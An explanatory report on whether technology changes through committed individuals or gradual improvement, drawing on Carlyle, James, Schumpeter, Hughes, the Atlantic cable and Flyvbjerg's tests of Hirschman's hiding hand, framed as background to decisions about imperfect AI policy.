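# Committed individuals and gradual improvement in technological change, and what they imply for imperfect AI policy

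## The two accounts and the claims they combine

Technological change is the process by which people create new techniques, bring them into use and improve them. Scholars have long offered two broad accounts of how it happens. In the first, technology changes because particular people, whom this report calls change-makers, commit money, reputation or authority to a specific plan before anyone can be sure it will work. In the second, technology changes gradually as many people make small improvements and recombine what already exists, and if one of them had not done the work, another would have.

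The dispute is now relevant to the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and AI laboratories have to decide whether to adopt rules they know are flawed or wait until they know more, and history seems to support either choice. However, each account combines several claims that can be true or false independently of one another.

### Great men and their society

The older form of the dispute was about history as a whole. The Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle argued in *On Heroes, Hero-Worship, and the Heroic in History*, a lecture series he began on 5 May 1840, that universal history "is at bottom the History of the Great Men who have worked here". He believed that everything people had accomplished was the outward result of great men's thoughts. The lectures covered the hero as god, prophet, poet, priest, man of letters and king, but none was about an engineer.

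The English philosopher Herbert Spencer attacked this view by asking where the great man comes from. He argued that if the man's origin is supernatural, the theory is theology, and if it is natural, he is a product of his society's past, as its language, knowledge and tools are. In that case, the changes he starts are mainly caused by earlier generations. Spencer also argued that James Watt, who improved the steam engine, could have done little in a tribe that had no iron or lathes.

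William James, an American philosopher and psychologist, quoted Spencer at length and rejected his argument in *Great Men and their Environment*, a Harvard lecture that the Atlantic Monthly printed in October 1880. He took his reply from Charles Darwin, who had separated the causes that produce a peculiarity in an animal from the causes that preserve it. Tall trees keep a long-necked giraffe alive, but they did not produce its long neck. James argued that unusual people likewise result from physiological causes that no student of society can trace. Society then adopts or rejects such a person, and if it adopts him, he changes it. The surroundings are necessary but not sufficient. James asked whether some other mother in Stratford would have had to bear a copy of Shakespeare if he had died in infancy.

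James thought surroundings mattered too. He accepted the example of Watt among people without iron, and concluded that a community stagnates without the individual's impulse, which in turn dies without the community's sympathy.

Spencer and James disagreed less than the tone of their quarrel suggests. Spencer imagined Watt without iron, James imagined Stratford without Shakespeare, and each concluded that the achievement would not have happened. At most, this shows that both the person and the conditions were necessary. Neither man established whether a society with the right conditions would have found a substitute for the missing person. James thought it would not, but his evidence was weak. He attributed the long stagnation of Sardinia and Corsica to the absence of anyone with enough patriotism and ability to rouse them, but his only evidence of that absence was the stagnation itself.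 Spencer's argument doesn't settle the question either, because a society can wholly produce a person without having anyone else who could take his place.

### The lone inventor and the many

In the 1920s and 1930s, the debate extended to technology. According to the economist W. Brian Arthur's *The structure of invention* (2007), a small group of American writers, including Ogburn, Usher and Gilfillan, rejected the idea that radical novelty was the work of genius. They described invention as people combining existing techniques into new ones. Usher still gave the individual a role. In his account, someone perceives a problem, chance or patient trial brings the needed elements together, the person sees the solution in an act of insight, and a long period of critical revision follows.

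Arthur finds that sequence vague because it does not explain how its central step, the insight, comes about. In his own version, the inventor links a need to a natural effect that could satisfy it, and then has to make the idea work physically. Each working part raises problems, and solving them may raise more, until every problem comes down to something people can build. Arthur also warns against expecting one pattern everywhere. Some technologies came from a person working alone and others from several groups with independent ideas. Some followed years of unsatisfactory versions, while others appeared almost complete. Because of this variation, a single well-chosen example proves little about technology in general.

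Some positions lie between the hero and the crowd. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *Bottom-up or top-down*, holds that a relatively small number of people push useful knowledge forward: the best scientists, artisans, engineers, mechanics and physicians. He borrows an image from the seventeenth-century experimenter Robert Hooke, who wanted a small, well-disciplined army to conquer the world of useful inventions. Such an army has no indispensable member, but most of the population does not belong to it.

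### Invention, innovation and the size of steps

Part of the disagreement comes from people talking about different stages of technological change. The economist Joseph Schumpeter divided it into invention (the creation of a new technology), innovation (its commercial introduction), and diffusion (its spread). Someone may be easy to replace at the invention stage but hard to replace at the innovation stage if, for example, many people have the idea for a machine but only one of them is willing to pay for a factory.

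Mokyr introduced another pair of terms to describe the size of an inventive step. A macroinvention is a radically new technique, and a microinvention is one of the small improvements that make such a technique useful. Mokyr (2010), in *The Contribution of Economic History to the Study of Innovation*, counts the water mill as a macroinvention. Centuries later, the English engineer John Smeaton made the mill substantially more efficient by testing one component at a time while holding the others constant. His improvements were microinventions, since the mill still did the same job in the same basic way.

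Arthur considers a technology radically new, rather than an improvement, if it achieves its purpose by a new principle. In the 1930s people detected approaching aircraft by listening for them. Radar did the same job by sending out radio pulses and picking up the echoes, so it was radically new. Watt's steam engine was an improvement, because it added a separate condenser to Thomas Newcomen's earlier engine but kept the same principle. Arthur adds that Watt's engine shows that improvements sometimes matter more economically than pure inventions.

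Large and small steps also depend on each other. Iyigun (2000), in *Technology Life-Cycles and Endogenous Growth*, quotes Mokyr's view that without big new ideas the drift of small inventions runs into diminishing returns, and builds a mathematical model around it. (Iyigun uses the word "innovation" for the improvement of existing machines, which differs from Schumpeter's usage.) In the model the quality *z* of a machine rises with each new generation *x* according to

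*z* = *Z* × exp(−1/*x*),

where *Z* is the highest quality that the underlying technology allows. The first generation reaches about 37 per cent of that ceiling, the second 61 per cent and the third 72 per cent. By the tenth generation the figure is 90 per cent, and the step from the ninth to the tenth adds only one percentage point. A new invention escapes the ceiling by multiplying the technology level by a fixed factor greater than one. Iyigun assumed this curve and did not estimate it from data, so the model illustrates Mokyr's claim without testing it. The dependence runs the other way as well, because people may never adopt a new technique that nobody has improved.

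### Three questions that people run together

The heroic and gradual accounts usually each answer three questions at once, though the answers can vary independently: whether particular people were needed or others would have done the same thing, whether progress came in large steps or small ones, and whether the people involved foresaw the result. In the heroic account, an indispensable person made a leap and saw where it led. In the gradual account, anyone might have done it, the steps were small, and nobody saw the whole.

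Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed the calculus, a large step that the world would have had without either one of them. Historians call such cases multiple discovery. Smeaton, by contrast, worked deliberately, by a method he chose, and advanced by small steps. So did Watt much of the time. Watt wrote in 1794 that theory was inadequate even in mechanics, and that when one thing failed the engineer should try another. We cannot infer from the size of these steps whether somebody else would soon have made the same improvements.

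Foresight is harder to define, because a person can foresee the purpose of a device without foreseeing its consequences. Arthur stresses purpose, arguing that people designed radar to do a job and that it did not emerge from random variation in the radio circuits of the 1930s. Mokyr stresses consequences. He argues that inventors usually understand only part of the physical or chemical process they rely on, and that other people later combine their inventions with techniques they never had in mind. The outcome of a successful invention therefore often surprises its inventor, for better or worse.

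Commitment doesn't guarantee a significant result either. Mokyr recounts that eighteenth-century improvers, including leading scientists, worked on farming and disease with much the same energy that others brought to cotton and steam. They had a few local successes, but their main goals required knowledge that no one had at the time, and the chemistry that eventually transformed agriculture came decades later. Mokyr observes that historians tend to look at the fields where success was attainable. This is a serious problem for arguments based on famous change-makers, because histories mostly leave out the people who were just as committed but failed.

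### What counts as transformative, and compared with what

A technological change, fast or slow, is transformative if it lastingly alters what a society can do or produce and opens the way to further improvement. The essay *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?* describes how gradualist historians, using new methods of growth accounting, came to see Britain's Industrial Revolution as slow. In their view, the spinning jenny, the steam engine and the factory arrived gradually, in a few small sectors. Few people would deny that the result was still transformative.

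Lasting effect is the more demanding part of the definition. In a lecture, Mokyr imagines a world in which technology stopped advancing after the techniques that emerged between 1750 and 1800. Cotton would have replaced wool, inefficient steam engines would have replaced some muscle work, and wrought iron would have become plentiful, but sustained growth would not have followed. Printing, iron casting and three-masted ships had likewise appeared in the fifteenth century without leading to continuing acceleration. On this view, the Industrial Revolution was different because progress continued. Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for identifying the prerequisites of sustained growth through technological progress (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Joel Mokyr*, 2025).

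Mokyr's imagined world is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if some person, event or policy had been absent. Every claim about who or what transformed a technology rests on one, even if it is unstated. A useful counterfactual has to cover both whether the change would have come and when. James, for example, was certain that the American reform movement of his day would triumph, but he also believed that it would make more progress in one year with an adequate leader than in ten without one. His figures were only an impression, but the two beliefs are compatible, because a leader can greatly speed up a change that would have happened anyway.

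The size of an inventor's contribution depends on how much later the invention would otherwise have appeared. Suppose an invention is worth £10 million a year to its users, and without its inventor someone else would have produced it three years later. The inventor's contribution is then about £30 million, even if people use the invention for a century. If nobody else would ever have produced it, the contribution over that century is about £1 billion.

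The calculation assumes that the substitute would have been identical, and James gave a reason to doubt this. He thought an observer could have predicted that Italy and Germany would each unite once someone started the process, but not that they would unite under a dominant state instead of as a federation, because that depended on which individuals happened to hold power. When the form of a change persists, the person who set it continues to make a difference after the delay no longer matters.

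The same reasoning applies to policy, where a change-maker may be a minister or the head of a laboratory. An imperfect policy is one that its makers adopt knowing that parts of it are missing, uncertain or probably wrong. If technology changes through people who act on imperfect plans, should governments and AI laboratories also adopt imperfect AI policies now? And if technology changes gradually, do they have time to wait for better evidence?

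## How a committed individual changes a technology

A person who changes a technology has to choose a goal that existing parts can't meet, raise money on a promise, find the component that holds the rest back, carry on after failure, and build an organisation that can work without its founder. The best-known theories about such people each explain only part of this process.

### Choosing a goal

The investor Peter Thiel thinks that people choose goals according to how they see the future. *Peter Thiel's CS183*, a student's notes from his Stanford course, contrasts a definite view, in which people can know and control what is coming, with an indefinite view, in which too much depends on chance. Someone with an indefinite view should diversify and keep options open, while someone with a definite view should find the single best project and commit to it, as engineers must calculate a rocket's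 path to the Moon before they launch it. Thiel believes that most Americans held the definite view until the 1950s or 1960s, and that by about 1982 they still expected a better future but no longer had a specific idea of how it would be better.

Thiel admits that this history is hard to test, and one of his examples shows the risk in a definite view. In the 1940s John Reber, a schoolteacher and amateur theatre producer, proposed building two dams across San Francisco Bay, filling in 20,000 acres and laying a 32-lane highway. Congress held hearings on the plan. Thiel admires an age that took such proposals seriously, but this one was unsound, partly because the freshwater lakes behind the dams would have evaporated too quickly.

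An ambitious goal often depends on a part that nobody makes yet. *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps* (Diamond, 2026), a critique of theories that explain technology by recombination, describes two ways Steve Jobs dealt with this at Apple. Jobs wanted a pocket music player that could hold many songs, but no small, cheap storage device had enough capacity. He worked on the iTunes software in the meantime, and the player became feasible when he learned in February 2001 that Toshiba was starting to make a miniature hard drive. For the iPhone, instead of waiting, he pressed the glassmaker Corning to produce a suitable glass that it had invented but shelved because it saw no market for it. Jobs offered to buy all that Corning could make in six months. Its chief executive, Wendell Weeks, objected that he had no factory capacity, but Jobs insisted, and Corning produced the glass in under six months.

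Diamond attributes the difference to urgency, since the phone mattered more to Jobs than the music player had. The phone also required less new technology. Its glass had already been invented and lacked only a factory, whereas for the music player Jobs would have had to develop a new kind of disk drive.

### Raising money on a promise

Joseph Schumpeter explained how someone pays for a plan that has not yet earned anything. *The Theory of Economic Development* starts from an economy he calls the circular flow, where firms do much the same thing every year and buy materials with the proceeds of earlier sales. Small adjustments can change this economy a great deal, and may eventually turn a small shop into a department store. Other changes, which he calls new combinations, can't come about by small steps. He wrote that people will never get a railway by adding mail coaches, however many they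 add. A new combination may be a new product, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of materials or a new way of organising an industry.

For Schumpeter, an entrepreneur is anyone who carries out a new combination. That person usually has no earlier sales to draw on and has to borrow. The bank's loan creates new purchasing power, which the entrepreneur uses to outbid established firms for workers and materials. This moves resources out of their old uses, so people can try something new even when the economy has no idle resources. Until the new product sells, the extra money has no extra goods to match it, which affects prices.

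In this theory the lender or shareholder bears the financial risk. Entrepreneurs bear it only if they also invest, as many change-makers do. Financiers can therefore stop good plans as well as bad ones. The American inventor John Fitch ran a steamboat on the Delaware River for a summer but, as Diamond recounts, could not raise the money to continue because his patent protection was weak. Robert Fulton later succeeded with a steamboat.

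Schumpeter described a mechanism of change and saw the entrepreneur as merely its "bearer". His theory explains why somebody has to do the entrepreneur's work, without implying that only one person could. People often read him as a champion of the exceptional individual, but he called it an annoying misunderstanding to think that he had reduced history to the personality of entrepreneurs.

### Finding the component that holds the system back

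The historian Thomas Hughes studied people who designed whole systems. In *American Genesis* he argues that machines such as the car and the aeroplane are usually components of larger systems, which also include people and organisations. A system builder makes all these components work together. Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for a component that lags behind the others and so limits the whole system. The term comes from the military, where it means a stretch of the front line that has fallen behind the general advance.

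Thomas Edison's electric network is his best-known example. Before Edison, the inventor Moses Farmer lit his own home with electricity from batteries for several years, then gave up. Edison wanted to sell light to a whole district from a central station, so he had to limit the cost of copper wire. The power *P* that a lamp uses is its voltage *V* multiplied by its current *I*, while the heat lost in a supply wire of resistance *r* is *I*²*r*. Doubling the voltage halves the current that a lamp of given power needs, so Edison could use a wire with a quarter of the copper and lose no more heat. The lamp's resistance, *V*²/*P*, would then have to be four times as high, so the cost of copper meant that Edison needed a high-resistance filament.

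Edison worked out the requirement first, but finding a material that met it took much longer and was largely trial and error. Works in Progress' *Thomas Edison, tinkerer* describes how he first tried platinum and sent 1,400 letters to local governments around the world in search of a supply. But platinum filaments needed very tight winding and a delicate insulating coating, and they blackened the bulb even in his best vacuums. Edison and his team went back to testing one material after another until a carbon filament lasted 13 hours.

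People can also hold a system back. According to American Heritage's *We Get Technology We Deserve*, Hughes describes in *Networks of Power* how apprehensive small-town councils in Victorian England stopped electrification for years. Progress was also slow in the United States. Edison opened his Pearl Street station in New York in 1882, but only 8 per cent of American households had electricity in 1907, rising to 34.7 per cent in 1920 and 80 per cent in 1941, according to the lecture slides *The System Builders*. Crawford (2022) notes in a review of *American Genesis* that by then large corporations and research laboratories had replaced independent inventors as the main source of industrial progress. Edison's commitment therefore explains the start of the network much better than its spread to most homes.

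### Carrying on after failure

The English engineer George Stephenson had to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway across a large bog called Chat Moss. Francis Giles, an engineer with twenty-two years' experience, told a parliamentary committee that no engineer in his senses would try it. Drains filled up almost as quickly as the workers dug them. Stephenson planned to float the line on a kind of raft made of branches and woven wooden frames topped with gravel, but near the Manchester edge everything the workers tipped in sank. After weeks of this, the railway's directors began to despair. Stephenson told them to keep filling, because the material was having an effect they couldn't see, and eventually the embankment rose. Diamond retells this story from Samuel Smiles's Victorian biography.

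Stephenson was right, but the promoter of a hopeless project could have told his directors the same thing. The embankments he had already built for the Stockton and Darlington Railway were a better reason to trust him. Smiles is also a biased source, since he wrote his lives of engineers largely to show the value of perseverance.

Schumpeter thought entrepreneurs had motives besides money, including "the will to conquer" and "the joy of creating" (quoted in an article from NYU Stern). Such motives can keep someone working after the likely profit no longer justifies the effort, whether or not the plan is sound.

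The person who persists may not be the inventor. Frank Hursey, an engineer who sold machines for making oxygen, discovered that the mineral zeolite could stop severe bleeding. He wrote to ten companies and received only one reply, a rejection, so he gave up and let his patent lapse. Bart Gullong, a salesman Hursey hired for the oxygen machines, later turned the discovery into a product called QuikClot. The army's top medical officer refused to consider it, so Gullong publicised testimonials from marines and sailors whose lives it had saved, and lower-level army officers began buying it from funds they controlled.

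The case shows, as Diamond argues, that an invention can go nowhere without an entrepreneur. But Gullong had to persuade the holder of a competing patent not to sue, so at least one other person had been working on something similar. We therefore can't assume that soldiers would otherwise never have had such a product.

### Building an organisation that lasts

In 1094 the Chinese engineer Su Song completed an elaborate clock tower for the emperor. Invaders dismantled it in 1127 and took the parts to Beijing, but Diamond writes that they could not put them back together. They did not have the people who understood the parts. Company founders face a milder form of this problem. Schumpeter held that people are entrepreneurs only while they are carrying out something new, and that their heirs can inherit their fortune but not their role as entrepreneurs.

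Samo Burja, who founded the consultancy Bismarck Analysis, has a theory of history in which working institutions come from founders and do not evolve gradually. He told Palladium that new "social technology", such as a working code of laws or a new way of organising an army, is scarce and comes from individuals and small groups. He considers Napoleon's conscription system and legal code more important than his victories, partly because countries often kept the code after driving out his armies. In *Functional Institutions are the exception*, Burja writes that founding a working institution from scratch is much easier than repairing a broken one.

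However, the same essay attributes the working institutions we see to selection effects and denies that humans are particularly good at making institutions work. If many people start institutions and mostly the functional ones survive, then founders supply the variants, but the overall process is still evolutionary, much like the one William James took from Darwin. Grajzl and Murrell (2016), in *A Darwinian Theory of Institutional Development Two Centuries Before Darwin*, found many elements of this view among lawyers in seventeenth-century England.

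One reader of Burja's essay objected that it supported bold claims mostly with anecdotes and simple models, and Burja replied that the evidence was in the works he had linked. His most specific estimate is a guess he gave Palladium that about 80 per cent of Silicon Valley's companies would exist even if nobody there believed in founders, and that the missing 20 per cent would be the most interesting ones.

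### Cyrus Field and the Atlantic telegraph

Cyrus Field, a New York merchant, went through all these steps. In the 1850s the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took more than a week. Field wanted to lay a telegraph cable along the ocean floor. In 1856 he went to London and, as he recalled in *How the Atlantic Cable Was Successfully Laid*, organised the Atlantic Telegraph Company with John Brett, Charles Bright and a Doctor Whitehouse.

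He had to raise money before anyone knew whether a signal would cross such a distance. American Heritage describes a test in which Samuel Morse joined ten circuits of 200 miles each and passed up to 200 signals a minute through them. Based on this result, the British treasury promised £14,000 a year, or 4 per cent of the expected £350,000 cost, in return for priority for government messages. The United States also offered support, though the bill passed the Senate by a single vote.

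According to PBS, no ship in 1857 could carry all 2,500 nautical miles of cable the company needed, so two warships each carried part of it. That August the cable broke after the crews had laid more than 350 miles. Robert Stephenson, whose father had heard experts dismiss the Chat Moss scheme, wrote that the failure had been inevitable and that he had predicted it. A financial panic then forced Field's own firm, which owed more than $600,000, to suspend payments.

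He tried again in June 1858. A storm nearly sank one of the ships, the *Agamemnon*, and the cable snapped again. Shares that the company had issued at £1,000 fell as low as £300. A third attempt succeeded in early August, and the price rose to £920 that day, according to The New York Review of Books. Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the new line took 16 hours to send a message of 98 words, far slower than Morse's test had suggested, and that a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words. After about a month the insulation failed, and the cable that the investors had paid for stopped working.

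Eight years passed before another cable worked. The American Civil War took up half of that time, but Grace attributes most of the delay to lack of support. The public had lost confidence, and Field did not raise enough new capital until 1864, with help from Thomas Brassey and John Pender. He now had better components. The new cable was about twice as heavy as the old one, and the *Great Eastern*, a far larger ship than any before it, could carry all of it. The physicist William Thomson had also invented a reflecting galvanometer, which could detect very weak currents and, according to *Cyrus West Field*, helped make the cable usable.

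The *Great Eastern* set out in July 1865 and had laid 1,062 miles of cable when the cable snapped and its end sank, 600 miles from Newfoundland. PBS quotes Field as saying that they had learned a great deal and would lay the cable the next summer. He formed another firm, the Anglo-American Telegraph Company, and in July 1866 the ship completed a 1,852-mile line that kept working. The crew later recovered the lost cable and finished that line too.

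Grace suggests that Field's perseverance may have brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years, but she gives no number. He seems to have led all five attempts, invested substantial money of his own and kept raising funds when few others were interested. But his partners in London already knew the submarine cable business, and he had competitors. *The Story of the Atlantic Cable*, a history by Charles Bright, describes a separate North Atlantic telegraph project that sent out an exploring expedition in 1860. In 1865 the American company Western Union began an overland line to Europe through Alaska and Siberia, which it abandoned after Field succeeded. Field's failure in 1858 may also have delayed a working cable by helping to frighten investors away.

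A plausible range is two to ten years. The low figure applies if a competitor would have had a working line by about 1868, and the high one if investors would have held back until long deep-sea cables had proved reliable elsewhere. About five years seems a reasonable central guess, though it depends on a judgement about what competitors would have done.

### Brunel's *Great Eastern*

The ship that laid Field's cable, the *Great Eastern*, was itself the result of one man's commitment. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the leading British engineer of his day, designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, and as far as Grace can tell, it existed because he thought it would be a good idea. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship.

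The Great Eastern failed as a passenger ship. The Far East route never had enough traffic, and on the Atlantic the ship could not compete with those already in service. A boiler explosion on the maiden voyage killed six people. A rock later tore a hole 83 feet long in the outer hull, and no dry dock in the United States was big enough for the repair. The owners ran at a loss for years and sold the ship in 1864. It then worked as a cable ship until 1874. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

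Like Field, Brunel had a definite goal, backing and ability. But there were not enough passengers for his ship, and persistence would not have changed that. Grace found no sign that anyone had intended the ship for cable work, so Brunel had not planned its main success.

It is less clear how much Field needed Brunel's ship. PBS states that his second effort required a ship larger than any ever built. Grace doubts that such a ship was strictly necessary, because two ordinary ships had laid a cable in 1858. The new cable was much heavier, though, and using a single ship avoided having to join two halves in mid-ocean. Brunel's investors lost money on the ship, but it probably saved Field some time and trouble.

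### The change-makers nobody writes about

Diamond bases his case for the individual on biographies, and asks whether inventors and entrepreneurs were all deluded when they thought they were struggling. They clearly were struggling, but competitors struggle too, and we can't tell from one person's effort whether someone else would have succeeded a few years later.

A more serious difficulty is survivorship bias, because few histories cover committed people who failed. If Field had given up in 1865, few people would now know his name. Anyone who succeeds after an early failure must have persisted, so their biography will always show persistence, however rarely persistence leads to success. The same applies to boldness. Suppose that 1,000 people commit to difficult projects, that 900 of them are unusually bold, and that 2 per cent of both the bold and the cautious succeed. Of the 20 who succeed,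 18 will be bold. A reader of their biographies would conclude that boldness caused their success, although in this example it made no difference.

Diamond also mentions people who failed. Samuel Langley had generous government funding for his flying machine, but it crashed into the Potomac seconds after take-off. Preston Tucker and John DeLorean failed to establish new car companies, and so did Shai Agassi, whose electric-car company, Better Place, depended on having enough efficient charging stations. Diamond contrasts Agassi with Elon Musk, who improved the batteries and chargers himself when the existing ones were not good enough for Tesla. This may well be why Tesla survived, but Diamond is explaining an outcome he already knows. At the start, both were committed founders with definite plans, and an observer might not have been able to tell which would succeed.

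Thiel recognises that skill is hard to separate from luck. To do so, he says, one would have to start Facebook 1,000 times under identical conditions and count how often it worked. Since nobody can do that, he points to people who have founded several very successful companies, such as Jobs and Musk. Repeated success is better evidence of skill than a single success, but the first brings money, contacts and a reputation that help with the second, so the two are not independent.

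A fair sample would include everyone who committed to a goal before anyone knew how it would turn out. For submarine telegraphs, a researcher could take every company that issued a prospectus between 1850 and 1870 and record its goal, its funds and what its engineers then knew. The researcher would follow all of them to a fixed date, including those that never laid any cable, and count both the investors' losses and any benefits to other people, such as those from the *Great Eastern*. The researcher would also need to study similar goals that nobody pursued with much determination, in order to measure how much commitment adds and not just how often committed people succeed.

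Such a study would have to be large, because success is rare. If 2 per cent of ordinary projects succeeded and strong commitment doubled the rate to 4 per cent, a researcher would need about 1,100 projects in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Diamond's paper discusses a few dozen people, most of whom he chose because they had succeeded.

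## Whether it pays to start with a flawed plan

Dams, railways and other large public works projects come closer to such a sample, because the failed ones leave records too. Researchers have used them to test the economist Albert Hirschman's argument, in *The principle of the hiding hand* (1967), that planners can benefit from not knowing how hard a project will be. If he was right, it may be worth starting on an imperfect plan that a better-informed planner would have rejected.

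### The hiding hand

One of the eleven development projects Hirschman studied was a paper mill that opened in 1953 on the Karnaphuli river in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. Its planners expected to make pulp from the bamboo forests upstream. In the mill's seventh year, the bamboo variety that supplied about 85 per cent of its raw material flowered, which happens only once every 50 to 70 years, and then died. Nobody had known that the dead bamboo would fall apart on its way down the river. The managers imported expensive pulp while they looked for a better supply. They set up an organisation to collect bamboo from villages across the province, began cutting other timber, and started research on fast-growing plants that could replace some of the bamboo.

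Hirschman doubted that this was only luck. He argued that people underestimate their own creativity, because they can't count on an idea before they have had it. If they saw every difficulty in advance, they would turn down many projects they could complete. But they also underestimate the difficulties, so they start. By the time the trouble appears, they have spent money and staked their reputations, so they work hard to find solutions they would never have trusted themselves to find. He called this the hiding hand, after Adam Smith's invisible hand, because it hides the difficulties.

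Suppose a project is worth £12 million and will cost £10 million once its managers have found ways around its problems. A planner who foresees the problems but not the solutions expects it to cost £15 million and rejects it. A planner who foresees neither expects it to cost £8 million and starts, which is the right decision. However, the second planner would also have started if no solutions existed and the true cost was £15 million. Planners who don't foresee problems start both good and bad projects, so the value of their ignorance depends on how many of each there are.

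The difficulties also have to appear late. Hirschman compared two British colonial schemes in East Africa that ran into similar financial trouble. After a few years, administrators abandoned the first, a plan to grow groundnuts. The second, the Owen Falls hydroelectric station in Uganda, lacked the customers its planners had expected, but it was already a large, permanent structure when this became clear, so the electricity board built transmission lines to reach new customers in Kenya and in smaller Ugandan towns. Hirschman admitted the station's survival did not prove the original investment had been wise. He also thought planners should outgrow the hiding hand as they gained experience, because those who depend on it are more likely to make major errors.

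### What happened to 2,062 projects

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor of project management at Oxford, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein extend the term to planners who underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. On their reading, Hirschman expected projects to be both harder and more rewarding than planned, whereas the planning fallacy implies that they will be harder and less rewarding.

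In *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, Flyvbjerg tested the two predictions on 2,062 projects in 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. He divided each project's actual construction cost by the estimate at the time of the decision to build, after removing inflation. To measure benefits, he divided actual usage, normally in the first year, by forecast usage. Usage meant traffic for a road or railway and electricity output for a power station.

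He had cost figures for 1,603 projects, which on average cost 1.39 times the estimate. He had benefit figures for 786, which on average delivered 0.90 times the forecast benefits. Only 327 projects had both figures, and on average they cost 1.53 times the estimate and delivered 0.89 times the forecast benefits.

Measuring how often the hiding hand rescues a project requires comparing costs and benefits within the same project, which is possible only for the 327. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2015) found that the benefit ratio was higher than the cost ratio in 22 per cent of them, or about 72 projects. Denmark's Great Belt bridge, for example, cost 45 per cent more than planned but delivered 90 per cent more benefit. In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, a reply to critics, Flyvbjerg (2018) accepted that the hiding hand exists and put its frequency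 at one project in five. He applied that result to all 2,062 projects, although he could have classified only the 327.

The one-in-five figure counts projects whose benefits beat the forecast by more than their costs did, not projects that were worth building. A bridge that costs 20 per cent more than planned and carries 10 per cent more traffic counts against Hirschman, even if it is well worth having. Whether a project is worth building depends on how far its expected benefits exceeded its expected costs at the start. If planners expected benefits of twice the costs, the average cost overrun and benefit shortfall among the 327 projects would leave benefits of about 1.16 times the costs (2 × 0.89 ÷ 1.53). If they expected benefits of only 1.5 times the costs, the ratio would fall to 0.87, and the project would lose money.

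A few very large successes could in principle outweigh many failures. Flyvbjerg tested this and concluded that the projects that fit Hirschman's pattern did not make up for the rest. But he used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares projects by rank rather than by how much they gained or lost, so one enormous success would hardly affect the result.

Hirschman's evidence can't show how often the hiding hand works. Flyvbjerg cites Hirschman's biographer, who found that many of the managers Hirschman interviewed thought their projects had failed, and that Hirschman privately admitted wanting to emphasise unexpected successes. Hirschman's eleven cases therefore have the same survivorship bias as biographies of inventors.

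Even the paper mill is a doubtful success. Flyvbjerg agrees with one of his critics that the mill became "a disastrous development failure". Hasan (2019), in *Is Karnaphuli Paper Mills going bust?*, reports that the mill held a good share of the market until the 1990s. According to Prothom Alo's *Govt moves to revive ailing Karnaphuli Paper Mills*, it now runs one of its three machines and makes about 3,000 tonnes of paper a year, a tenth of its original capacity. The mill kept running for decades after the bamboo crisis, but a state-owned company can keep its customers for a long time without repaying the original investment.

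### What the tests leave out

Lepenies (2018), in *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding*, objects that Hirschman was describing a disposition of project managers, which people misunderstand when they put it to a large statistical test. Flyvbjerg answers that Hirschman wrote that people "typically" take on new tasks because they look easier than they are. But that sentence explains why people start, not how often they succeed. In his 1967 essay, Hirschman wrote only that they "sometimes even succeed". The tests refute the claim that the hiding hand usually rescues a project, but not the claim that it sometimes does. How often it does still matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to start.

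Another objection, from Ika (2018) in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, is that Flyvbjerg's measure of benefits ignores what a project yields over its whole life, including unintended effects. The San Lorenzo irrigation project in Peru, which Hirschman studied, had such effects. Political changes delayed it for years, but during the delay it became a pilot for small family farms and trained administrators who could apply the lessons elsewhere.

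Flyvbjerg replies that projects with a poor first year tend to keep falling short. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, it had only 45 per cent of the train passengers that planners had forecast for its opening year. He also cites a review of transport projects in which wider benefits, where they existed, typically added 10 to 20 per cent. Adding 20 per cent to the average benefit ratio of 0.89 gives about 1.07, still far below the cost ratio of 1.53. This is a good answer for roads and railways, but a weaker one for a project like San Lorenzo, where much of the benefit was what people learned.

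Ika also analysed 161 World Bank projects and found the hiding hand more common than the planning fallacy. His data came from supervisors who used a seven-point scale to rate a project they remembered. Flyvbjerg points out that four of the seven points counted as success. Even on this generous measure, only about 13 per cent of the projects fitted the hiding hand and 3 per cent the planning fallacy.

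*A Test of Hirschman’s Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023) provides better evidence on lifetime benefits. It covers 43 dams completed between 1977 and 2015, and values 40 years of each dam's electricity at what it would have cost to produce with fossil fuels. Twenty-three of the dams went more than 10 per cent over budget. Fourteen of these (33 per cent of the sample) were still worth more than they cost, and nine (21 per cent) were not. The fourteen gained $11.259 billion in total, almost five times the $2.335 billion that the nine lost.

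The 33 per cent is not directly comparable with Flyvbjerg's one in five, because a dam passes this test if its benefits exceed its costs, even if those benefits fall short of the forecast. The benefits also depend on the price of the fuel the dam replaces, so rising fuel prices could make a dam pay without any ingenuity from its managers. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins add that the World Bank appraises projects to a higher standard than usual, which may be why so many of the dams recovered from their surprises. Their results support starting a carefully studied project before every risk is known, but give little support for starting a careless one.

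### What one success has to pay for

Suppose a government starts five projects at £10 million each and only one succeeds. If the other four produce nothing, the successful one has to return £50 million, five times its cost, for the government to break even. If the government can instead recognise and stop each failure after spending a tenth of its budget, it loses £1 million on each of the four and spends £10 million on the fifth. The total is £14 million, so the success has to return only 1.4 times its cost.

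More generally, if a share *p* of projects succeed, and the government spends a fraction *s* of the budget on each failure before stopping it, each success has to return *M* times its cost, where

*M* = 1 + *s*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

The answer changes if some failures go unnoticed, if they have some value, or if they harm other people:

| What happens to the four failures | What the success must return |
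|---|---|
| All run to completion and produce nothing | £50 million |
| All run to completion and recover 60 per cent of their cost | £26 million |
| Two stop after a tenth of the money, two run to completion and produce nothing | £32 million |
| All stop after a tenth of the money | £14 million |
| All stop after a tenth of the money, but each has already done £5 million of harm | £34 million |

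The second row is probably more realistic than the first for public works, since a railway with too few passengers still carries some.

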